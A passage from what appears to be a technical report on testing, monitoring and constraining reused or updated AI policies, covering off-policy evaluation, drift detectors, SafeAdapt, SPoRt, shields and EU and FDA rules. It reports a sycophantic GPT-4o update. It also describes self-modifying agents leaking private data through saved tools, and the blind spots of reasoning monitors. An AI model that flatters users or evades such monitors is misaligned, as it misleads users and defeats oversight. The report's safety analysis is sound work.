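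OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had that version and users shared it. An agent that has spent months writing its own notes is harder to restore, because returning it to a point before a bad note also discards everything useful it has learned since.

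OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give more weight to the hands-on testing that experts spend significant time on before each launch.

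## How can unsafe behaviour in a reused policy be detected?

Engineers can look for unsafe behaviour before release, by running the policy or studying old records, and can monitor the policy after release. All of these methods need data, which teams that reuse policies often lack. A test can also miss unsafe behaviour because it measures something else, as OpenAI's tests did, or because the behaviour is rare.

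### How many clean episodes are enough?

Suppose that a policy violates a constraint in a share $p$ of episodes. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes $n$ test episodes without a violation, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its violation rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A policy with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Sixty episodes without a violation give a limit of 5 per cent, and 300 give a limit of 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such episodes, or about three weeks of continuous running for a robot that completes one episode a minute.

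A team can run fewer test episodes if it accepts less confidence in the result. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers testing policies whose inner workings are unknown, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes.

In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, then froze each program and tested it on 100 new table layouts. A program passed if it had at least 95 successes and no safety aborts. An abort occurred when the robot pushed an object out of its workspace or dropped one off the table. Of 20 programs, 12 reached 95 successes, but five of those failed because they had one to four aborts.

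A program that aborts in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of passing this test. If a team tests three such programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 75 per cent. The researchers ran four of the rejected programs on 300 more layouts. One that had aborted once in its first test did not abort again, while another that had aborted twice aborted eleven times. One of the seven programs that had passed later aborted during reuse.

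The rule of three also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the policy will encounter in use. On the frozen lake without slipping, the old policy takes the same route every time, so 30,000 episodes provide no more evidence than a single episode. If they all take place on the original lake, they provide no evidence about a hole that opens later. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that failure-free certificates for AI agents depend on such assumptions, which audits do not test.

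### Judging a new policy from old records

A team that has records of an older policy at work on the same task may be able to use them to judge its replacement. Off-policy evaluation estimates from such records how well a new policy would do, without running it. The most direct method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

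$$\hat{\rho}_i = R(\tau_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of recorded episode $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the number of steps. The average of $\hat{\rho}_i$ over the records estimates the new policy's expected return. To estimate safety instead, an engineer can set $R$ to 1 for episodes without a violation and 0 for the rest.

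The probabilities that describe the dynamics cancel out of the formula because both policies face the same dynamics. Records from a source task with different dynamics are therefore unsuitable. The old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one might take, so its records from the changed lake would not help evaluate a policy that reaches the goal.

An average can be high by luck, so it is not enough to justify a release. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. They cap every weighted return at a number $c$, so that a few huge values cannot dominate. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the capped value is also valid for the original. Let $Y_i$ be the capped values, $V$ their sample variance and $1-\delta$ the confidence. The bound is

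$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

They tested the method on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley. Each episode had at most 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 recorded episodes was about 316. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the method's 95 per cent lower bound was 0.154. An older inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a bound of −5,831,000, which is useless because the return can't fall below 0.

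The best cap in this experiment was about 100. With the same cap and only 100 recorded episodes, the formula's last term alone would be 8.7, far more than the highest possible return of 1. A lower cap would shrink that term but also discard more evidence.

### Why long episodes defeat the method

Suppose the old policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks one of them with probability 0.9. Each time this favoured action appears in a record, the record's weight is multiplied by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. A record with the favoured action at all 50 steps has a weight of $1.8^{50}$, or nearly 6 trillion, but the old policy would produce such a record only about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. A record with the favoured action at 25 of the 50 steps has a weight of about 8 trillionths.

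The expected weight is exactly 1, but even with 100,000 records the average would usually be far below 1, because the records with the largest weights would be missing. This is dangerous if an engineer uses the method to estimate cost directly, since an estimate near zero makes the new policy look safe. A lower bound on the probability of a safe episode avoids that mistake, because missing records lower the bound.

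The data may not show that the estimate is bad. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 over 4 steps to 5.8 billion over 64. The variance measured from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, even though the true variance is higher. This happened because the episodes responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

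If the engineer can observe the full state, there is no need to multiply ratios over a whole episode. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proposes weighting each step by how often the two policies would be in that state at that time:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\hat{d}_t^{\,\text{new}}(s_t)}{\hat{d}_t^{\,\text{old}}(s_t)}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,r_t.$$

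Here $\hat{d}_t(s)$ estimates the probability that each policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ come from episode $i$. The proven error bound grows polynomially with episode length, not exponentially. On the slippery lake, the method would need estimates for only 16 cells at each step. A robot with a camera, or an assistant working through someone's email, rarely has such a compact and complete description of its state.

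Some recent work makes progress on narrower questions. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that without a fully observed state, the variance of general methods still tends to grow exponentially, and considers only policies close to the current one. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) estimates the difference between two policies in live use more precisely by exploiting the situations in which they behave alike. That advantage disappears when rewards depend on long sequences of actions. These methods therefore suit a small update to a policy better than a move to a very different task.

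### Testing before and after an update

Engineers can also give the old and updated versions the same tests, with the same starting conditions. Suppose both versions fail on the same 60 of 1,000 tasks, the updated version alone fails on another eight, and the old version alone fails on one. The totals are 68 and 61, a gap that could easily be due to chance if the versions had been given different tasks. In a paired test, only the nine tasks where their results differ matter. If the update made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these tasks, and the chance of the updated version failing on at least eight of the nine would be $10/512$, about 2 per cent.

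The team should choose the tasks beforehand, because searching for tasks on which only the updated agent fails, as in SEABench, exaggerates the difference. The tests should also include the old task and unusual starting points. Unusual starting points can expose unsafe choices off the policy's usual route, like those in the apple-collecting world.

Running every test twice requires a lot of compute for agents that take many steps. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, reduce this by combining old records with fewer new runs. They wanted to add a gate that refuses a coding agent's command if its risk score is too high and lets the agent try again. They replayed 7,200 recorded episodes to find the first command in each that the gate would have refused. If there was none, the recorded outcome still applied. Otherwise the record could not show what the agent would do after a refusal,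 so they restored the computer's saved state at that point and let the agent continue.

The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent broke a rule. The researchers would accept a gate only if they were 95 per cent confident that this share was at most 0.25, and similarly confident that the agent still completed enough tasks.

| Gate | Records alone | Records and new runs | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
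| Refuses a command in 14% of episodes | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Refuses a command in 41% of episodes | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 |

The researchers could not decide whether to accept either gate from the original records alone. After adding the new runs, they rejected the first gate and accepted the second, and the live tests led to the same decisions. The new runs took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide on both gates, not counting the calls used to produce the original records.

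The records also need to show when each violation happened. For a gate that ends the episode instead of allowing another try, the researchers could certify a violation rate of at most 0.064 when the records included this timing. Without the timing, they could not tell whether a violation came before or after the stop, and the limit rose to 0.159.

These savings depend on how much of each episode stays the same. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, they could not determine the outcome of any episode from the old records and would have had to rerun every one from the start. A fine-tuned policy could have the same problem, because its actions may differ from the original policy's as early as the first step.

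### Adding up small deviations

Tests before release can't cover every change that happens afterwards, so engineers also monitor the policy while it runs. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, tracks one number $e_t$, such as the distance between a robot's predicted and actual positions. Let $\nu$ be the normal average of that number and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The test updates a score at each step,

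$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

For example, suppose that the normal error is 1 centimetre, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$. From step 4 onwards, a worn joint roughly doubles the error:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (cm) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
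| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The alarm goes off at step 9, the sixth step with the fault. An alarm that required a single error above 3 centimetres would not have gone off.

If the average error rises by $\delta$, the alarm takes roughly $h/(\delta - k)$ steps to sound. With the values above, that is six steps for a rise of 1 centimetre and thirty for a rise of 0.6 centimetres. A rise smaller than $k$ gives the score no upward trend, so the test will often miss it. The test is also poorly suited to faults that cause harm in one step, such as a fall through the ice. Lowering $h$ or $k$ makes the alarm sound sooner but causes more false alarms.

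The number can also measure performance. For instance, a falling reuse gain would suggest that an old policy no longer fits the task, but it would not show whether the policy has become unsafe.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Out-of-distribution detectors compare the agent's current experience with data from normal operation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight of them on a simulated moon lander controlled by a DQN policy. It fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of 500, with 20 flights for each kind.

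One detector measures ensemble disagreement. It trains $M$ models to predict the next state and scores how far their predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}$ are from the average prediction $\bar{s}$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

A prediction-error detector compares the predictions of several models with the state that actually follows. Another detector uses time-series features, such as the average and trend of recent readings.

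The table gives averages over the nine faults for these three detectors and CUSUM. AUROC is the probability that a step after the fault gets a higher score than a step from a normal flight, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The next column gives the share of normal steps that would set off an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. Delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. If no alarm came, the delay is recorded as 334, the number of steps left in the flight.

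| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The prediction-error detector was the best at telling faulty steps from normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest error in a set of normal data, and most faulty steps had errors below that. A lower threshold would have raised alarms sooner but caused more false ones. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which detects unusual actions, uses a threshold that 1 per cent of normal examples exceed. At that rate, a 500-step episode would have about five false alarms.

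Some faults were much harder to detect than others. The next table gives, for each fault, the results of the detector with the highest AUROC.

| Fault | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled sensor readings | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0% | 0 to 1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine stuck on one command | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements from one moment on | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
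| Gradually growing movements | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed sensor readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detectors did best on corrupted sensor readings. They were slower and less reliable at detecting changed dynamics, which a reused policy is at least as likely to encounter. Small changes were harder to detect than large ones: the prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.93 when the fault made each movement 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.61 when movements were only 15 per cent larger than normal.

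Each method has weaknesses. Time-series features did little better than chance on delayed readings, and no better than chance on the fault tied to the main engine. CUSUM did not perform best even on gradual drift, which should suit it, so its success probably depends on which number it tracks. Ensemble disagreement does not measure what happens after an action. If the ice became slippery, models trained on firm ice would still all predict that moving down from cell 4 leads to cell 8, even when the agent slid into the hole at cell 5. Disagreement is more useful when the state itself is unfamiliar, as it was in the CoinRun experiments.

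None of these methods can detect a tightened cost limit, or a new hazard that looks exactly like something harmless. In one of the mazes that Balloch used, lava that had been safe became harmful, so there was no sign of the change until the lava caused harm.

A flawed comparison can also make a detector look better than it is. One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly similar flights diverge. It had an AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault. But its scores also rose late in normal flights, and its AUROC fell to 0.54 when they compared the same moments in faulty and normal flights. The benchmark covers one policy in one environment, and it tests whether detectors recognise faults, not whether an alarm would come in time to prevent a crash.

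### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so engineers can monitor that reasoning too. Das and colleagues examined the reasoning of agents built on Kimi K2.5. They followed each risk, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, from its first appearance to the agent's final plan. Agents that had changed themselves left 46.6 per cent of these risks unresolved, compared with 27.8 per cent for unchanged agents.

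The researchers built a monitor that uses such patterns. GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate language model, first labels the risks in the reasoning. A classifier trained on earlier examples then scores the labelled reasoning for risk. If the score is high enough, GPT-5.6 Sol gives a second score for whether a risk is still part of the plan, and the monitor flags the response only if that score is also high. On examples held back from training, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71 per cent) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

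The monitor caught about 90 per cent of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent when it had changed its tools and skills. An agent can reason sensibly and then call a saved tool that leaks private data. The fault is then in the tool's code and may not show in the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting outputs as well as reasoning.

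Harmful outputs made up 41 per cent of this test, far more than most operators would expect in ordinary use. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 outputs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones. Roughly 14 out of 15 alarms would be false.

The method also needs access to the full reasoning. Grok 4.3's reasoning was encrypted, so the researchers could not analyse it. They had only summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning, and in these, unresolved risks were slightly less common among agents that had changed themselves. The clearest warning sign in Kimi's reasoning was therefore missing from Luna's summaries.

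### When target data is scarce

When violations are rare, a shortage of data can hinder detection even more than it hinders learning. A robot might learn a task well in a few hundred episodes, but the same number of test episodes without a violation can only rule out violation rates above about 1 per cent. After ten such episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

Further training worsens the shortage of test episodes, because episodes from before an update do not test the updated policy. If a team updated a robot every five hours, as often as Cursor updates Composer, it could fit at most 300 one-minute test episodes between updates. Off-policy evaluation can use older episodes, but it needs a great many. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concluded that the bounds of Thomas and colleagues required too much data for fields such as robotics. Its own methods use a learned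 model of the dynamics and need far less data, but they give only approximate confidence bounds.

Detectors that run alongside the policy may be less affected by the shortage of target data, since they can learn what is normal from the source task, where data is often plentiful. But a team reusing someone else's policy may not have the source data. It would also need some target data to measure how often harmless differences cause false alarms. Mittag and colleagues used 30 normal flights throughout, so their results don't show how quickly detection gets worse with fewer.

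More data can reveal unsafe behaviour that a team still cannot remove. On their hardest task, stacking three bowls, Bai and colleagues first gave the program-writing agent 43 usable practice layouts, so an abort with a 3 per cent chance would appear only about once. In three later attempts they gave it 128. The aborts then appeared in the agent's feedback, and in one attempt it reduced them from 36 to 4, but it never eliminated them. All three finished programs failed the 100-episode test, with three to eight aborts each.

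## How can changes to a reused policy be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can restrict an update in advance so that the new policy stays close to an old one whose safety they have already checked. This complements testing, which can catch an unsafe update only after training has produced it. How much the restriction helps depends on how safe the old policy was.

### A box around the old parameters

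Elastic weight consolidation pulls parameters back towards their old values, but a strong enough reward can overcome the pull. SafeAdapt (Anisimov et al., April 2026) sets hard limits instead.

An engineer first supplies a function that labels the unsafe actions in every state of the source task. On the original frozen lake without slipping, moving right from cell 4 is unsafe because it leads into the hole at cell 5. A rule such as "never step towards an adjacent hole" is enough, so the engineer doesn't need to know the full dynamics. The algorithm uses the labels to list the safe actions in each of the eight cells next to a hole.

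The algorithm then looks for a box around the old policy, which allows each parameter $i$ to range from $\theta_i^{\text{old}} - w_i$ to $\theta_i^{\text{old}} + w_i$. Every policy in the box has to choose a safe action in every listed cell. The box contains infinitely many policies, so the algorithm can't test them one by one. Instead it uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network. For example, if a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. Repeating this through every layer gives a worst case for the whole box, and the algorithm makes the box as large as it can while that worst case is still safe.

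Finally, the agent trains on the new task as usual, but after every update the algorithm clips each parameter back into its range:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\; \theta_i^{\text{old}} - w_i),\; \theta_i^{\text{old}} + w_i\big).$$

In the earlier example of elastic weight consolidation, an action became unsafe once a parameter moved by more than 0.5, and a strong reward moved it by 0.6. A certified box would limit the movement to 0.5 or less, however strong the reward.

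### Why 75 per cent is enough

To certify a box, the algorithm uses an easily calculated condition that guarantees a safe choice. In a state with $M$ safe actions, their total probability must exceed $M/(1+M)$.

With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the safe actions' combined probability is above that, at least one of them must have a probability above 25 per cent. The unsafe action has less than 25 per cent, so the most probable action is safe. The same argument works for any number $M$ of safe actions, because their average probability is above $1/(1+M)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that.

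The certified box is smaller than it needs to be for three reasons. First, a policy can fail this condition and still choose safely. If the safe actions have probabilities of 40, 15 and 10 per cent and the unsafe one has 35, the most likely action is safe even though the safe actions total only 65. Second, the algorithm applies the strictest threshold to every state. On the lake this is 75 per cent, although cell 6, which lies between two holes, would need only 67. Third, interval bounds get looser with each layer of the network.

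The guarantee assumes the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that sampled actions according to their probabilities could still make an unsafe move almost a quarter of the time.

### Safe on the old lake, unprotected on the new one

The table sets SafeAdapt beside the other methods that Anisimov and colleagues tested on the 4x4 lake, with ten runs for each.

| Method | Safe episodes on old lake | Reached goal on old lake | Reached goal on new lake |
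|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

In one of the ten SafeAdapt runs, the policy stayed safe on the old lake but no longer reached the goal there, because the box protects only safety. On an 8x8 lake, SafeAdapt solved the new task in 88 per cent of runs, while the other two methods solved it in every run. All the methods used the same network size and at most 50,000 steps of further training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger network or more training would close the gap.

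The guarantee covers only the source task, so the agent may fall into the new holes any number of times while it learns the new lake. The box can also rule out good policies. If the hole moves from cell 5 to cell 9, the agent can still learn the route through cells 1, 2, 6, 10 and 14. If another hole then opened at cell 2, the only way to the goal would be through cell 5, but no policy in the box could take that route.

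SafeAdapt also requires a finite number of states, a complete list of hazards and at least one safe action in every state. If the ice is slippery, cell 6 has no safe action, because any move from it could end in the hole on its left or the one on its right. A robot with continuous sensor readings doesn't have a finite number of states, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous tasks to future work.

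If the old policy chooses an unsafe action in any listed state, no certified box exists and the algorithm stops. A policy trained only for reward could easily fail this check in cells it never visits. The experiments avoided this by training each old policy on the safety labels before computing its box. This training needs no new episodes, but it can only correct unsafe actions that someone has labelled.

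### Limiting changes in action probabilities

For many tasks, nobody can list every unsafe action. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start instead from an estimate of how often the old policy violates a constraint. They then cap how much more probable the new policy can make any action:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

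Consider one possible episode of $T$ steps that contains a violation. Under the old policy, its probability is

$$P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Switching to the new policy changes only the $T$ action probabilities, and none of them grows by more than a factor of $\alpha$. The episode therefore becomes at most $\alpha^T$ times as probable. Adding up all the episodes that contain a violation gives

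$$p_{\text{new}} \le \alpha^T p_{\text{old}},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two policies' violation rates.

Suppose the old policy violates the constraint in one episode out of 1,000 and the cap is 1.05. For episodes of 100 steps, the new rate is at most $0.001 \times 1.05^{100}$, or about 0.13. For 150 steps, the formula gives 1.5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a rate below 0.01 over 100 steps, the cap would have to be about 1.023. The new policy could then raise an action's probability from 10 per cent to only 10.2 per cent. The same multiplication of ratios makes off-policy evaluation unreliable for long episodes.

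The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every step of every harmful episode becomes more probable by the full factor. Cloete and colleagues measured the gap between the bound and the actual violation rate with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Missing the time limit or entering the hazard counted as a violation. From about 10,000 episodes with the old policy, they estimated that its violation rate was below 0.9 per cent. They then trained the robot to be faster. To keep $T$ small, they made it choose actions a tenth as often and limited episodes to 21 steps.

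Even so, the bound reached 100 per cent at a cap of about 1.25, while 1,000 test episodes at each setting indicated that the true rate stayed below about 2.5 per cent. At a cap of 1.12, the bound was 10 per cent, which is barely useful, and the robot reached the goal only 2 per cent sooner.

Gains were larger with caps far too loose for the proof to cover. A policy trained under a cap of 100 was 14 per cent faster, and tests still indicated a violation rate below about 2.5 per cent. Another policy, trained without regard for the hazard and then given adjusted action probabilities to fit the same cap, was 19 per cent faster but violated the constraint much more often. Training under such a loose cap can evidently help, but only tests can show whether the resulting policy is safe.

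Unlike SafeAdapt, SPoRt limits violations on the task the agent is currently learning, because the agent runs only the capped policy, even during training. However, the bound holds only if the hazards, dynamics and starting positions stay the same. If firm ice turns slippery, for example, the probability of a sideways slide rises from zero to one in three, and no finite factor can bound that increase. The method is therefore better suited to a new reward in a familiar setting than to a new setting.

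It also needs an old policy that varies its actions, because any action the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. The old lake policy always makes the same move in a given cell, so it couldn't change at all. Because the cap can't be lower than 1, the bound can never show that a new policy is safer than the old one. Estimating a limit on the old policy's violation rate also takes data. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.001 requires about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

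### Keeping the old policy where data are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) limits changes to the old policy where data is scarce. The agent learns from a fixed dataset collected by running the old policy on the target task, and counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears fewer times than a chosen threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

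Here is an invented example for one state, with a threshold of 10, the value used in the experiments of *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019):

| Action | Times recorded | Estimated value | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Down | 52 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 31 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Up | 13 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |

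If moving left looks best but has been tried only four times, the agent doesn't act on that estimate. A higher threshold for the number of tries makes mistakes from unreliable estimates rarer but leaves less room for improvement. By the accompanying theorem, the new policy's expected return is, with high probability, no more than a small margin below the old policy's.

"Safe" here refers to return, as in Guo's work on choosing sources, so the theorem does not limit violations. An engineer could subtract a penalty for violations from the reward, but the theorem would then cover the combined total, not the safety limit itself.

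The method also assumes that the old policy is a sensible choice where data are scarce. If that policy is dangerous in a rarely visited state, the new one will be too.

On the changed lake, the agent can't learn to avoid the new hole at cell 9, however many records of the old policy it has. The old policy always moves right from cell 8, into the hole, so the records contain many examples of that move and none of the other three. The agent has to copy the old probability of zero for the three untried moves, which leaves all the probability on the move into the hole. To avoid the hole, it needs experience of the other moves, for instance from a simulator or supervised exploration.

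Staying close to the old policy can also preserve planted faults. Only the most aggressive fine-tuning removed the fault from the walking robot's world model, and a tight limit on updates would prevent changes that large.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users or machines and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad update, but the team gathers evidence about the update more slowly.

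Suppose a service handles 100,000 episodes a day and a new version violates a constraint in one episode out of 10,000. A full release would cause about ten violations a day. A release to 1 per cent of users would cause one every ten days on average, and the team would need about 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the team moved on after five hours, it would have about 200 episodes, which could rule out only violation rates above about 1.5 per cent.

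The choice of early users also affects which problems a trial finds. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes private previews, where developers give selected business customers early access to an update. Specialised customers can reveal problems in their own field that are hard to reproduce in other tests. But a trial detects only the problems it measures, and OpenAI's live trial of its GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy.

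Rollback means restoring an earlier version when an update goes wrong, though it can't undo harm already done. A team can roll back quickly only if it has kept everything the earlier version needs, which for a self-evolving agent includes its notes and tools.

Restoring an old version is also policy reuse, so it carries the usual risk that conditions have changed. If a hole has moved onto the old lake policy's route since that policy was last used, rolling back sends the agent into it. A fallback therefore needs regular testing under current conditions.

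### Approving changes in advance

The next version of an AI system may behave differently from the one regulators approved. The United States and the European Union have both adopted rules that let developers describe certain changes in advance and make them later without a new approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers include a predetermined change control plan in their application to sell a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that such a plan may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

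For example, the maker of software that recommends insulin doses might plan to retrain it on data from new patients. The plan could require each new version to keep blood glucose in the healthy range at least 80 per cent of the time for patients whose data it was not trained on. Some changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

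The current version is the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. As the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, FDA guidance sets out the agency's thinking but does not create legally enforceable duties.

The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A substantially modified system must be assessed again. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, adds that the first assessment must have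 covered the change. CERRE concludes that the system's learning must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

For most listed high-risk uses outside biometrics, including hiring and education, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore writes the plan for future changes and judges whether it is acceptable. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how often they need another.

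An update that follows its plan can still cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the scores to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means something different, so the other two systems receive inputs outside the range for which their makers tested them. The alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

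The Act also makes a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system its legal provider, with all the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, then requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. This could supply some of the information that teams usually lack when they reuse someone else's policy. The original provider is exempt from this requirement if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

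Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article with the exception for learning systems was not postponed, so it formally applies already. It has little practical effect for now because the requirements that an assessment would check were postponed.

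According to the law firm Cooley, systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives the maker of an older system a reason not to change its design, even when an update would make it safer.

Other parts of the law are unsettled. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how the AI Act and EU medical-device law apply together to devices that keep learning. The amendment also removed most of the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in machinery, which would include many industrial robots. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.

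General-purpose assistants fit the rules least well. CERRE notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to judge changes against. An assistant that rewrites its own instructions or adds tools may start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job applicants, without anyone having decided to use it for that. CERRE says it is unclear who would then be responsible.

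## How can an adapting agent be stopped from taking unsafe actions?

A tight limit on updates can keep an agent from learning what a new task requires. Engineers can instead let the policy change freely but restrict the agent's actions. A separate component can block dangerous actions, a safer policy can take over temporarily, or the agent can weigh the risks of several old policies before it acts. These methods mostly address a shortage of target data, where every accident during learning does serious harm.

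### How a shield works

A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. Engineers build one from an abstract model of the task that keeps only what matters for safety. On the frozen lake, the model keeps the positions of the holes and the cells each move could lead to. It doesn't need the reward or exact probabilities.

The algorithm starts with $W_0$, the set of all cells that are not holes. It then repeatedly removes any cell in which every action could lead outside the set:

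$$W_{n+1} = \{\, s \in W_n : \text{some action in } s \text{ can lead only to cells in } W_n \,\}.$$

When no more cells drop out, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining set. Every cell in that set has at least one allowed action. If the model is right, an agent that starts in the set can therefore never fall into a hole, whatever its policy proposes.

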